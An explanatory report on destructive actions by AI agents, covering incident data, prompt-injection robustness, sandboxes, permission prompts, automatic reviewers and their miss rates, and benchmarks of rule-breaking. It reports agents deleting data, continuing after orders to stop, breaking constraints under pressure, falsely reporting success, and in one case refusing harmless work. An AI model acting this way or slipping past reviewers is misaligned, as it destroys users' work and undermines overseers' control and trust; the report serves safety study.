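Sol was OpenAI's most capable model at its release, but it went beyond users' intent more often than GPT-5.5. Its greater capability may not be the cause, because OpenAI also changed how it trained and prompted the model. Earlier models relied on extra prompts urging caution to avoid overwriting users' data. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to avoid this without those prompts, and also made it more autonomous.

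Explicit prohibitions don't always stop an agent from overreaching. In 38 of the reports studied by Zhong and colleagues, the model violated an instruction that was still in its context, the limited amount of text it can take into account. In another 28, the instruction had dropped out of the context, usually after the program running the model condensed a long conversation. Zhong and colleagues argue that no improvement to the model can prevent this second problem. But a developer could have the program reinsert the most important rules before every step.

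An agent may also continue after a user tells it to stop. 24tv.ua's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия* reports that in February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, connected an assistant called OpenClaw to her email. It had worked correctly on a test account, but on her main account it began to delete and archive hundreds of messages and continued despite her orders to stop.

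### Planted instructions

An agent reads web pages, emails and files written by strangers, and any of them may contain text that looks like an instruction. Planting such text as an attack is called prompt injection. A more persistent agent may encounter more of it because it reads more.

Models have become much better at resisting known attacks. On OpenAI's test of attacks through connectors, which link a model to outside services, the robustness score rose from 0.649 for GPT-5.1 to 1.000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On attacks through search results and function calls, it rose from 0.423 to 0.910. General skill probably isn't the main reason, since Terra, a cheaper and less capable version of GPT-5.6, scored higher than Sol on the second test, at 0.946. Training against this kind of attack seems to matter more, but attackers can still invent new ones.

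Prompt injection has caused only a small part of the known damage that looks accidental. It contributed to the incidents in 21 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* likewise finds that researchers mostly demonstrate prompt injection on products already in use, while harm in practice has come mostly from agents' own decisions.

### Why confessions explain little

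After the PocketOS deletion, the agent wrote, "I violated every principle I was given." Such confessions are weak evidence of why an agent acted. A model generates them like any other text, by continuing the conversation, which now includes the damage and often an angry question from the user. The model can reread its earlier commands and any reasoning it wrote down, but it may have no reliable access to the computation that produced them. It is likely to apologize for breaking the rules whether it overreached or mistook one disk for another.

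Agents' accounts of what they did are often wrong, even about simple facts. Zhong and colleagues found 152 reports that described how the agent reacted to the damage. In 68% of them, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. In 21% it apologized, and in 11% it made false claims, such as inventing test results. One agent stated "No problems occurred" immediately after erasing a file.

A confession may still be useful as a report of damage. In the junction case, the agent wrote "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something" and described what it had deleted. A user can check such a description against the disk, but can't check a stated motive that way. Zhong and colleagues illustrate the tendency to ignore rules with an agent's later statement that it gets "focused on solving the problem" and skips checking them. That statement may be true, but the agent's command log is better evidence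 that it ignored a rule, and neither establishes why it did.

To learn more, investigators could restore a copy of the system to its state before the deletion and run the agent 100 times with the original instructions, then 100 times with the disk clearly labelled as production. If deletions fell from 30 to 2, the agent's mistake about the disk was probably an important cause. If they stayed near 30, overreach would be a better explanation.

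## What stands between a destructive action and lasting damage

A destructive command causes lasting damage only if no barrier stops it and nobody can undo its effect. A barrier is anything outside the model that stops a harmful action or limits the damage, such as a sandbox, a human reviewer or a backup. If a run contains at most one such command, the catastrophic-action rate is the product of three factors:

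*c* = *a* × *b* × *u*

*a* is the share of runs in which the agent attempts something that could end in catastrophe, *b* is the chance that the attempt gets past every barrier and takes effect, and *u* is the chance that nobody can undo the effect before the harm becomes catastrophic. The table shows an invented example in which each factor falls to a tenth of its original value.

| | Before | After |
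|---|---|---|
| Runs with a destructive attempt (*a*) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Attempts that take effect (*b*) | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| Effects that nobody can undo (*u*) | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| Catastrophic-action rate (*c*) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |

A firm that starts 10,000 runs a day would go from one catastrophe a day to one in nearly three years. A tenfold improvement in any one factor cuts *c* tenfold. A firm that buys its model from a developer usually has more control over *b* and *u* than over *a*.

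It helps to measure how often agents attempt destructive actions separately from how often a safeguard stops them. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents, which crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs when they had neutral instructions and nothing to stop them. None did when a gate rejected destructive requests, but the gate had to reject requests in 5 of 90 steps. These samples are small. A firm that saw only the zero crossings might wrongly conclude that its agents no longer needed the gate.

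### When one cause defeats two barriers

The multiplication works only if *b* reflects the actions that agents attempt in real use and *u* reflects the ones that get through. Firms often measure them under other conditions. Suppose the firm in the "after" column got its *u* of 1% from drills in which its staff restored a backup 99 times out of 100. If the backups are on the same volume as the database, and 20% of the destructive actions that get through delete the whole volume, then *u* is 20% + 80% × 1%, or 20.8%, and *c* is about 1 in 480,000 instead of 1 in 10 million.

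The firm has to move the backups somewhere the same command can't delete them. More drills would not reveal the problem, because the backups still exist during a drill. Making ordinary restores ten times more reliable would barely help, since *u* would still be above 20%.

PocketOS lost its backups this way, but according to Particle News, the company's cloud provider, Railway, eventually recovered the data from off-site disaster backups, which the command had not affected.

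### Sandboxes

According to OpenAI, the Codex sandbox determines where the agent can write, whether it can use the network and which paths stay protected. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so they don't depend on a model's judgment. Willison trusts such deterministic restrictions much more than a second model that reviews commands.

Most of an agent's work fits inside a sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use of Codex, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox.

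A sandbox does not protect the files that the agent needs to change. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes the files that a project can regenerate and then rebuilds them. The project's Makefile defines what `clean` deletes. If that includes the source code and version history, the sandbox does not prevent their deletion, because they are in the folder where the agent may write.

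The work of maintaining a sandbox gives users a reason to switch it off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because users must configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. The Codex users who lost their home folders had typically turned the sandbox off.

### Narrow credentials

An agent can't delete a database if none of its credentials allow deletion. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, recommends removing the delete action from the agent's tools and keeping credentials out of the sandbox. In remote sessions of Anthropic's Cowork product, a separate proxy adds credentials to outgoing requests, so the agent never holds a token that it could misuse elsewhere.

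This fails when a token allows more than its owner thinks, as at PocketOS. It can also fail when an agent acts through a tool with wider access than its own. Clinton warns that an agent could delete a production resource through an engineer's browser or command line.

An agent may also get help from another agent. Anthropic used an agent to respond to production incidents. It had read-only access to logs and could post in Slack and draft documents. In November 2025, the company replaced the agent's model, Claude Opus 4, with Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. The agent then began asking a second agent, which could write code, to fix the problems it found. A human still had to review each fix before it reached production, so the new behaviour did no harm. But an assessment based only on the first agent's own permissions would have underestimated what it could cause.

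### Confirmation by a person

Many agents ask the user before running a risky command. This works only if the user reads the request and understands what the command would do, and frequent requests make both less likely. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak's account of Cursor's automatic reviewer, observes that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts.

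Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in 1,000 were dangerous.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because people who approve quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. The testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. Developers might be more careful with their own files, though they also face these prompts every day for months.

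Frequent permission requests also lead people to remove the check. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. Nearly half of active command-line users have written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python command, which is practically the same as allowing everything, since a Python script can delete files. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI had the same kind of rule.

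People seem to pay more attention to questions that are rarer and more meaningful. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, although many users may just prefer another approach.

### Automatic review

An automatic reviewer is a second model that decides whether the agent's next action may go ahead. Claude Code's version, auto mode, lets the agent read files and edit project files without review. It sends most other actions, including shell commands, to the reviewer. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Auto mode withholds the agent's explanations, because they might persuade the reviewer to approve a bad action, and the output of the agent's tools, because it might contain planted instructions.

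The review has two stages. A fast filter first blocks anything doubtful, and the model then reasons at more length about what the filter blocked. Anthropic reports that the filter alone missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. With both stages, auto mode missed 17% of dangerous actions and blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. If 100 of 100,000 reviewed actions were dangerous, the filter alone would catch about 93 of them but block about 8,500 harmless actions, whereas both stages together would catch 83 and block about 400.

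The 17% comes from only 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user authorized, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let Claude overwrite a shared version history.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests that left the exact target or scope unclear, such as cancelling "my stale job" when similar jobs belonged to other people. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 unsafe actions and blocked 22 of 111 safe ones. Of the 115, 51 were edits to project files, which auto mode does not review. For example, an agent that could not find the command for cancelling a job might delete the job from a file that listed all jobs.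 Few real systems keep such a list in a user's project folder, so this route may matter less in practice. But auto mode also let through 70% of the unsafe actions it did review.

The table gives the published error rates for auto mode and for the reviewers in Codex and Cursor.

| Reviewer | Harmful actions in the test | Missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode (Anthropic) | 52 real cases of overreach | 17% | 0.4% of ordinary tool calls |
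| Claude Code auto mode (Anthropic) | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% | 0.4% of ordinary tool calls |
| Claude Code auto mode (Anthropic) | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% | Not published |
| Claude Code auto mode (Ji and colleagues) | 142 unsafe actions after ambiguous requests | 81% | 20% |
| Codex Auto-review (Trębacz and colleagues) | Synthetic cases of overreach | 9.7% | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
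| Cursor Auto-review (Gomes and McPeak) | Internal and synthetic cases | Not published | Not published |

Each test used different actions, so these figures cannot be used to rank the products. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their result with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, but this is neither a miss rate nor a false-alarm rate, because it covers all blocks, some of which are presumably correct.

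Even if auto mode blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions, about 55% of runs in which it reviews 200 such actions will contain at least one false alarm. Most false alarms do little harm, because the agent receives the reason for the block and can try another way.

But each new attempt gives the reviewer another chance to make a mistake. If its errors were independent, a reviewer that misses 17% of dangerous actions would let through at least one of three attempts 43% of the time. Auto mode therefore returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A fixed rule doesn't have this weakness. The gate in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* rejected one agent's request seven times, even when the agent used an administrator's token from a backup file.

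Adding a person behind the reviewer may help less than expected. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused only 6 of those 116 (5%), compared with 15% of the commands that auto mode caught. The commands auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, so multiplying the two miss rates would understate *b*.

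The danger can't always be seen in the command itself. `make clean && make`, for example, doesn't show what the Makefile will delete. Wu and colleagues built a reviewer that first runs each command in an isolated environment without network access, then gives a model a list of what changed. If the model rejects the changes, the system restores the earlier state. They tested it on 682 tasks in which a seemingly ordinary request could cause harm. The agent caused harm in 19.7% of the tasks without a reviewer, in 14.8% to 18.8% with reviewers that judged only text, and in 6.7% with Wu and colleagues' reviewer.

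Wu and colleagues also tested pairs of tasks with identical requests and commands, where one version ran a harmful tool and the other a harmless one. Their reviewer blocked 62% of the harmless versions without the list of changes and 1% with it. In the main test, auto mode had the lowest rate among existing products, 14.8%, but Wu and colleagues ran it with an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so the result may not apply to the product Anthropic sells.

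### Delayed deletion and backups

Delayed deletion hides data and destroys it only after a waiting period. It works even if every earlier barrier fails, as long as the delay applies to the agent's command. Railway offered a 48-hour recovery window for volumes that customers deleted on its website. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread from April 2026, a customer asked to recover a deleted volume, and a Railway employee replied that commands sent by a program deleted volumes immediately and permanently. The recovery window therefore did not cover the method an agent was most likely to use.

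After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the two-day delay to these commands, an employee confirmed in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*. Railway also delayed deletion of the attached backups, according to daily.dev's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

Somebody still has to notice the loss before the delay ends. If an agent deletes a volume at 5 p.m. on Friday and the staff return at 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours have passed. The delay also doesn't protect against other ways of destroying data. An agent that empties a database's tables leaves the volume in place, so there is no deleted volume to recover.

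Backups can restore lost data, except for whatever changed since the last copy. With one backup a day, a failure at a random time destroys an average of 12 hours of work. Railway's *Backups* lists daily, weekly and monthly schedules. For its Postgres databases, Railway also offers point-in-time recovery, which continuously records changes in a separate storage bucket and can restore the database to any moment in roughly the past four weeks. The bucket protects the data only if the agent's credentials don't also let it delete the bucket.

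Neither barrier can undo a disclosure. If an agent publishes a password or a customer list, *u* is effectively 1, because the firm can't take the information back from people who have seen it. The firm can replace the password, but only barriers that act before publication can protect the list.

### How often agents act irreversibly

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides rare data on how often these conditions occur in real use, based on 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public API. Claude classified each call from its context. About 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way.

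These are a model's judgments, and privacy rules kept Anthropic from freely inspecting the underlying data. When its staff checked a sample, the actions Claude had labeled as having no human involvement were nearly always labeled correctly, but some that it had labeled as involving a human did not. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. Anthropic also could not tell real actions from tests, or see any review that customers carried out in their own systems.

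The 0.8% is the share of calls, not runs, that are irreversible. It is not an estimate of *a*, because most irreversible actions, like most emails, do no serious harm. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, a third of 50-call runs would contain at least one, but they probably cluster in certain kinds of work.

The share of calls that are both irreversible and unguarded could be anything from zero to 0.8%. Multiplying 0.8% by the 20% of calls without a safeguard gives 0.16%, but this assumes that irreversible calls are as likely to have a safeguard as other calls. Customers may protect their riskiest agents best, or they may give the most freedom to agents that do complex and consequential work. Anthropic found some sign of the latter. A human appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex.

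Supervision also changes as people gain experience. New Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who have completed 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that they are still watching. Watching can stop an agent that goes wrong slowly, but it is unlikely to have stopped the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds.

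The study covers a period when Claude Code asked for manual approval by default. By November 2026, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), so fewer of Claude Code's actions now wait for a person's approval.

### The same model at two firms

A deployer's catastrophic-action rate can fall without any change to the model. Railway's two-day delay lowered *u* for every agent that can delete a volume there. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the same agent model caused about two-thirds less harm when a better reviewer checked its commands.

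Suppose two firms use the same agent, which attempts a destructive action in 1 of 1,000 runs. The first firm gives it full access and keeps the backups on the database volume, so *b* is 1 and *u* is 20.8%, as in the earlier example. Its catastrophic-action rate is about 1 in 4,800. The second firm has barriers that stop 99% of attempts and separate backups that fail 1% of the time, so its rate is 1 in 10 million. Testing the model alone could at best measure *a*, which is the same for both firms.

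## Task success and rule violations compared across models

Destructive attempts (*a*) are too rare for most benchmarks to count. Several benchmarks record how often agents break a rule, such as a ban on deleting records or a duty to check a customer's identity. Most violations do little harm, so their rate is a poor estimate of *a*. But comparing violation rates across models can show whether models that complete more tasks also break fewer rules.

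### Why both rates might fall together

An airline's customer-service agent that misreads a fare rule may refund $500 instead of $50, failing its task and breaking a rule through the same misunderstanding. A model that understands requests, rules and tool outputs better should make fewer mistakes of both kinds. This argument applies best to harm caused by slips and wrong beliefs, which skill should reduce.

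Coding agents fit this pattern. *ANCHOR* (2026) tested whether many combinations of model and agent program follow the rules that come with a software project. Spearman's rank correlation between task completion and rule-following was between 0.87 and 0.91, depending on the combinations included. This correlation ranges from −1 for exactly reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

According to Rabanser and colleagues, greater capability would remove the need to measure reliability separately only if accuracy were perfect, since a model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. Even then, an agent could score perfectly and still cause harm if the benchmark ignores side effects, such as the agent deleting an unrelated folder after migrating a database.

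### Why they might part

An agent sometimes has to break a rule to finish a task. If this is true of 10 tasks in 100, a perfectly skilled agent that obeys every rule will complete 90% of them, and an equally skilled agent that ignores the rules will complete 100%. Training that rewards completion without checking whether the agent followed the rules will favour the second agent. It will also favour persistence, which helps on hard tasks but makes an agent more likely to look for a way around a prohibition.

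*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) reports that agents under high pressure followed fewer safety constraints and completed more of their tasks. A small model, Qwen3-8B, broke constraints mainly because it was overloaded, while GPT-4o wrote sophisticated justifications for breaking them. The paper concludes that better reasoning speeds up violations. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and its justifications are no better evidence of motive than agents' confessions.

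An agent may break a rule even though it would refuse a direct request to do so. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested models in simulated economic tasks and found that they committed violations in 10.1% to 29.5% of cases without being asked to. In one investment scenario, the agent had a target for returns and a limit on the size of its positions. Two models broke the limit in 92% and 94% of cases when left to pursue the target, yet all eight models refused every time the user asked them to break it, so a test of refusals alone would have missed these violations.

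The same experiment also offers some support for the first argument. GPT-5.4 broke rules unprompted in 11.4% of cases, about half the 22.9% rate of the smaller GPT-5.4-mini.

Rule violations can also increase while task success improves, even when the model stays the same. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents in a hierarchy delegated work to one another. In some of these, longer chains of delegation led to more unauthorized actions even when they improved task completion.

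### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. τ-bench simulates customers who want an airline to change or refund a booking. Earlier research had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used only the other 26.

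Each model attempted every task five times. In further runs, the researchers reworded the requests, changed the format of the data or made tools fail. They used the results to score four dimensions of reliability:

- Consistency is how similar the results, steps and costs are when an agent repeats a task.
- Robustness is how well accuracy holds up when wording, formats or tools change.
- Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its actual success.
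- Safety is how rarely the agent breaks rules, and how little harm it does when it breaks them.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years of releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Safety did better than most other measures, and each company's most capable model had the best compliance. Smaller models, however, were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

The safety score combines two others. Compliance is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule. The harm score looks only at the remaining tasks. Each gets the weight of its worst violation (from 0.25 for low severity to 1 for high), and the score is 1 minus the average weight, so a higher score means milder violations. The safety score is then:

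safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

Very different agents can get the same safety score. An agent that commits a minor violation in 8 of 100 tasks has a compliance of 0.92 and a harm score of 0.75. Another that commits a severe violation in 2 of 100 tasks has a compliance of 0.98 and a harm score of 0. Both have a safety score of 0.98.

Averaging safety into the overall reliability score would hide even more. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. Its safety score would be 0.99. If it averaged 0.80 on the other three dimensions, adding safety as a fourth would raise its overall score to about 0.85. They therefore leave safety out of the overall score and treat any decline in safety as a hard constraint.

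### Accuracy, compliance and severity

Across the 15 agents scored in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the more accurate agents tended to follow the rules more often. The rank correlation between accuracy and compliance is 0.84, or 0.68 without the three agents whose accuracy was below 30%. The least accurate agent (16.7%) followed the rules in 67% of tasks, and the most accurate (80.0%) in 99%. There were exceptions, such as an agent with 79.0% accuracy that broke rules in 6% of tasks, twice as often as one with 46.7% accuracy.

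The rank correlation between accuracy and the harm score is only 0.39. Two unrelated sets of 15 scores would show a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 15% of the time. So more accurate agents clearly broke rules less often, but it isn't clear that their violations were milder. The author calculated both coefficients from the tracker's rounded scores, and they are not results of the Princeton study.

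The harm scores are also hard to interpret. Even if every violation were of low severity, the formula would give only 0.75, yet the most accurate agent scores 0.88. The tracker probably averages the two benchmarks and counts a benchmark on which an agent broke no rules as a perfect 1. This would explain why five agents score 0.69 or more and the other ten 0.50 or less, and it fits their combined safety scores. Correcting for it raises the correlation to about 0.58. But 14 of the 15 agents then score between 0.38 and 0.50, a range so narrow that rounding could change much of the ranking.

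Another problem with the correlation between accuracy and compliance is that some violations are task failures by definition. The most common violation on τ-bench, a wrong charge or refund, also fails the task because it leaves the airline's database in the wrong state. On GAIA, the rules forbid stating false information as fact, so a wrong answer can also be a violation. The correlation would probably be lower for rules unrelated to the task, such as leaving other people's files alone.

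The violation counts also depend on a judge, GPT-4o, which read the record of each run. If it wrongly flagged 2% of clean tasks, an agent that never broke a rule would have a compliance of 0.98, about the same as the best agents on the tracker. GPT-4o rated severity from 0 to 10, and the researchers chose how to convert those ratings into weights. Under the judge's instructions, exposing personal data is high severity, rated 6 to 8, but the conversion treats anything from 5.5 to 8 as medium, with half the weight of the worst violations.

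Five runs of 26 tasks give only 130 runs per model on τ-bench. An agent that does something severe once in 1,000 runs on average has an 88% chance of doing nothing severe in those 130. Because the runs repeat the same 26 tasks, they provide less information than runs of 130 different tasks. A sample this small can distinguish a violation rate of 30% from one of 3%, but not 0.1% from 0.01%.

### Success without violations

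Some benchmarks count a task as a success only if the agent also kept every rule. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) calls this measure "completion under policy" and tests web agents on 375 tasks in business software, with rules such as asking the user before an irreversible step or not inventing missing data. Three agents running on GPT-4o completed an average of 24.3% of the tasks, but only 15.0% without a violation. About 38% of the completed tasks broke at least one rule.

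The agents completed 18.2% of tasks without breaking a rule when one rule applied, and 7.1% when five or more did. The number of rules had little effect on the completion rate when violations were ignored. Business software may impose dozens of rules at once.

*ANCHOR* found an even wider gap for a much newer model. Claude Opus 4.8, running in the coding tool Cline, completed 43.6% of its tasks but satisfied the whole checklist of rules in only 19.0%. Even if it completed every task in which it satisfied the checklist, it broke a rule in more than half of the tasks it completed, or at least 24.6% of all tasks.

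In other tests, the gap almost disappears. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) used an airline benchmark, a successor to τ-bench, and found that 95% to 99% of successful runs were free of violations. The success check compares the final database with the expected one, so a forbidden change usually fails the task as well. On AgentDojo, where success and rule-keeping are easier to separate, 71 of 570 successful runs contained a violation. In 26 of these, the forbidden action was the requested change.

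| Test | Agents or runs | Successes that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| ST-WebAgentBench (Levy and colleagues) | Three web agents on GPT-4o | 38% |
| *ANCHOR* | Claude Opus 4.8 in Cline | At least 56% |
| AgentDojo (*Policy-Verified Self-Training*) | 570 successful training runs | 12% |
| Airline tasks (*Policy-Verified Self-Training*) | 189 successful training runs without a policy gate | 5% |

These figures reflect the design of the tests more than the behavior of the agents. An agent is unlikely to satisfy every item on a long checklist, and many of the items may be trivial. No test in the table measures how often a completed task involves a catastrophe.

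In *ANCHOR*, the stronger combinations of model and program did better on both measures, but a user who sees that a task is done may still know little about whether the agent kept the rules on that run. For any one combination, the chance of satisfying the whole checklist was on average only 1.74 percentage points higher on successful runs than on failed ones. This comparison probably understates the link, because an agent that changes nothing breaks no prohibition, so failed runs can pass some checks by default.

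*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls such results "corrupt success". It concluded that procedural integrity, which includes obeying policies, was independent of success, but it tested only GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral, and three models are too few to establish this.

Ordinary benchmarks often don't check for side effects. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) reports that three of four coding tools, given a harmless request, deleted a file called `.env.old` without permission. *SNARE* (2026) found unauthorized extra actions in 19.51% of harmless coding tasks, and notes that completion benchmarks count such runs as successes. *SNARE* builds its scenarios to provoke this behaviour, so the figure is not an estimate of the rate in everyday work.

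The gap between plain completion and completion under policy counts only violations in successful runs, so it excludes cases where an agent empties a database and then fails its task. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests agents on aircraft emergency procedures, avoids this by also reporting the share of all runs without a safety violation. Subtracting the share of runs that were both safe and successful gives the share that were safe but incomplete.

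*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) also measures rule-keeping separately from task completion. Of its 555 tasks in customer-management software, 165 explicitly check that the agent left something undone or unchanged. Agents passed all of these checks in 84.8% to 95.2% of those tasks. Every model's success rate was 8.8 to 20 percentage points lower on those tasks than on the rest. Those tasks may be harder for other reasons, and the paper cautions against inferring that safety reduces usefulness.

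### Harmless because unable

A weak agent can look safe because it never gets far enough to do harm. Levy and colleagues tested three agents, and WebVoyager had the smallest gap between its two scores, 12.8% and 10.3%. It seldom reached the pages where the rules applied.

*ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect within individual models. It tested agents on simulated versions of Gmail, Slack and other office services, with 20 ordinary tasks and 24 safety tasks that tempted the agent to do something unsafe, such as deleting protected emails. Without instructions for using the services, six models running in the same agent program, OpenClaw, completed 0% to 8% of ordinary tasks and acted unsafely in 0% to 4% of runs on the safety tasks. The table shows the results after the researchers added instructions for the services and a list of working and safety rules.

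| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Safety runs with an unsafe action | Safety runs completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 23% | 50% |
| GLM-5 | 60% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 10% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 13% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 7% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39% | 23% | 26% |

Claude Opus 4.6 went from no successes and no unsafe actions to the highest success rate and a tie for the highest rate of unsafe actions. Some of its mistakes came from doing more than it was asked. For example, when asked for a one-time email cleanup, it created more than 23 permanent filters.

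Li and colleagues' data, from six models and 24 safety tasks, show no clear relation between capability and safety. This is a weaker claim than their conclusion that the two "do not track together". The 95% interval for the unsafe rate is 0% to 15% for GPT-5.4 and 8% to 40% for Opus, so even these two models' true rates might not differ. GPT-5.4's low rate also came partly from excessive caution. It refused 39 runs because it treated a harmless authentication warning as an order to stop.

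*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) suggests a way to separate caution from inability. At each moment when a phone-using agent could do harm, the paper records whether the agent acts safely, acts unsafely or does nothing useful. Suppose a weak agent acts safely in 10 of 100 such moments, acts unsafely in 10 and does nothing useful in 80, while a strong one acts safely in 80, acts unsafely in 15 and does nothing useful in 5. The weak agent does less harm overall. But when only safe and unsafe actions are counted, the weak agent is unsafe half the time and the strong one 16% of the time. If training made the weak agent more capable without changing how it chooses, it would become far more dangerous.

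Lack of skill can't explain why some strong models break rules more often than others. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) includes runs that pressure agents to meet a performance target but don't order them to meet it by any means necessary. Grok 4.20 misbehaved in 56.4% of these runs and a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro in 45.0%. Claude Opus 4.7 did not misbehave in any run of the whole benchmark, though its true rate could be as high as 8.8%. Developers' training methods probably explain more of this difference than skill does. The kind of temptation also matters, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-lowest unsafe rate of the six models on the simulated office services.

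## Destructive-action rates in developers' and government tests

AI developers test for destructive actions more directly than most public benchmarks do. In a staged test, they set up a task in which a careless agent would overwrite or delete something, and count how often the tested agent does so. In a deployment simulation, they let a new model continue real work sessions that an older model began, and count how often it misbehaves and how badly. Staged tests produce higher rates because every run includes a situation where a careless agent would do damage, while most ordinary sessions don't. OpenAI publishes both kinds of result in its system cards.

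### Tests with conflicting edits

In September 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) mentioned data destruction only as a possible result of a prompt injection attack. Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) treated it as a risk of ordinary work, since simple requests such as "clean the folder" can lead an agent to run commands that erase data. OpenAI also noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered the user's edits.

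For example, a user might change a line in a settings file while an agent is rewriting it. The agent might then see a change it didn't make and restore the last version it knows, discarding the user's work. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, rewarded the model for leaving them alone, and introduced a test of how well models preserve such edits. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes the same training for the next Codex model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes an additional measure for the following model, a prompt instructing the agent to clarify conflicting edits with the user before it proceeds.

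The GPT-5.6 card gives two scores for this kind of test. The first is for leaving the planted changes and data intact, and the second also requires the agent to complete its task. The last column of the table shows the second score divided by the first.

| Model | Nothing overwritten | Nothing overwritten and task completed | Share completed when nothing was overwritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88% | 44% | 50% |
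| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 44% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 73% | 32% | 44% |

Within the GPT-5.6 family, the larger models did better on both scores. But Sol overwrote data in 17% of cases, compared with 12% for the older GPT-5.5. Sol also completed slightly more of the tasks in which it overwrote nothing, so both models had a combined score of 44%. If OpenAI had published only that score, readers would not have known that Sol overwrote data more often.

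OpenAI describes Sol's avoidance score as slightly below GPT-5.5's. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, calls this a scary place to see performance going backwards. The card doesn't report the number of runs. With 100 runs per model, two equally careful models would differ by at least five points about a third of the time, and with 500 runs each, about one time in 40.

Earlier models relied on extra prompts urging caution, which may also explain part of the gap. If GPT-5.5's 88% was measured with such prompts, the comparison is between a model with a safeguard and one without. The gap would still matter to users who moved from one to the other, but it would be weaker evidence of a difference between the models themselves.

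OpenAI trained the Codex models on conflicting edits and then tested them on the same kind of edits, so a good score on this test doesn't show that an agent is careful in general. An agent could learn to respect a user's changes and still follow a link into the wrong folder, or delete a cloud volume it mistakes for a test copy.

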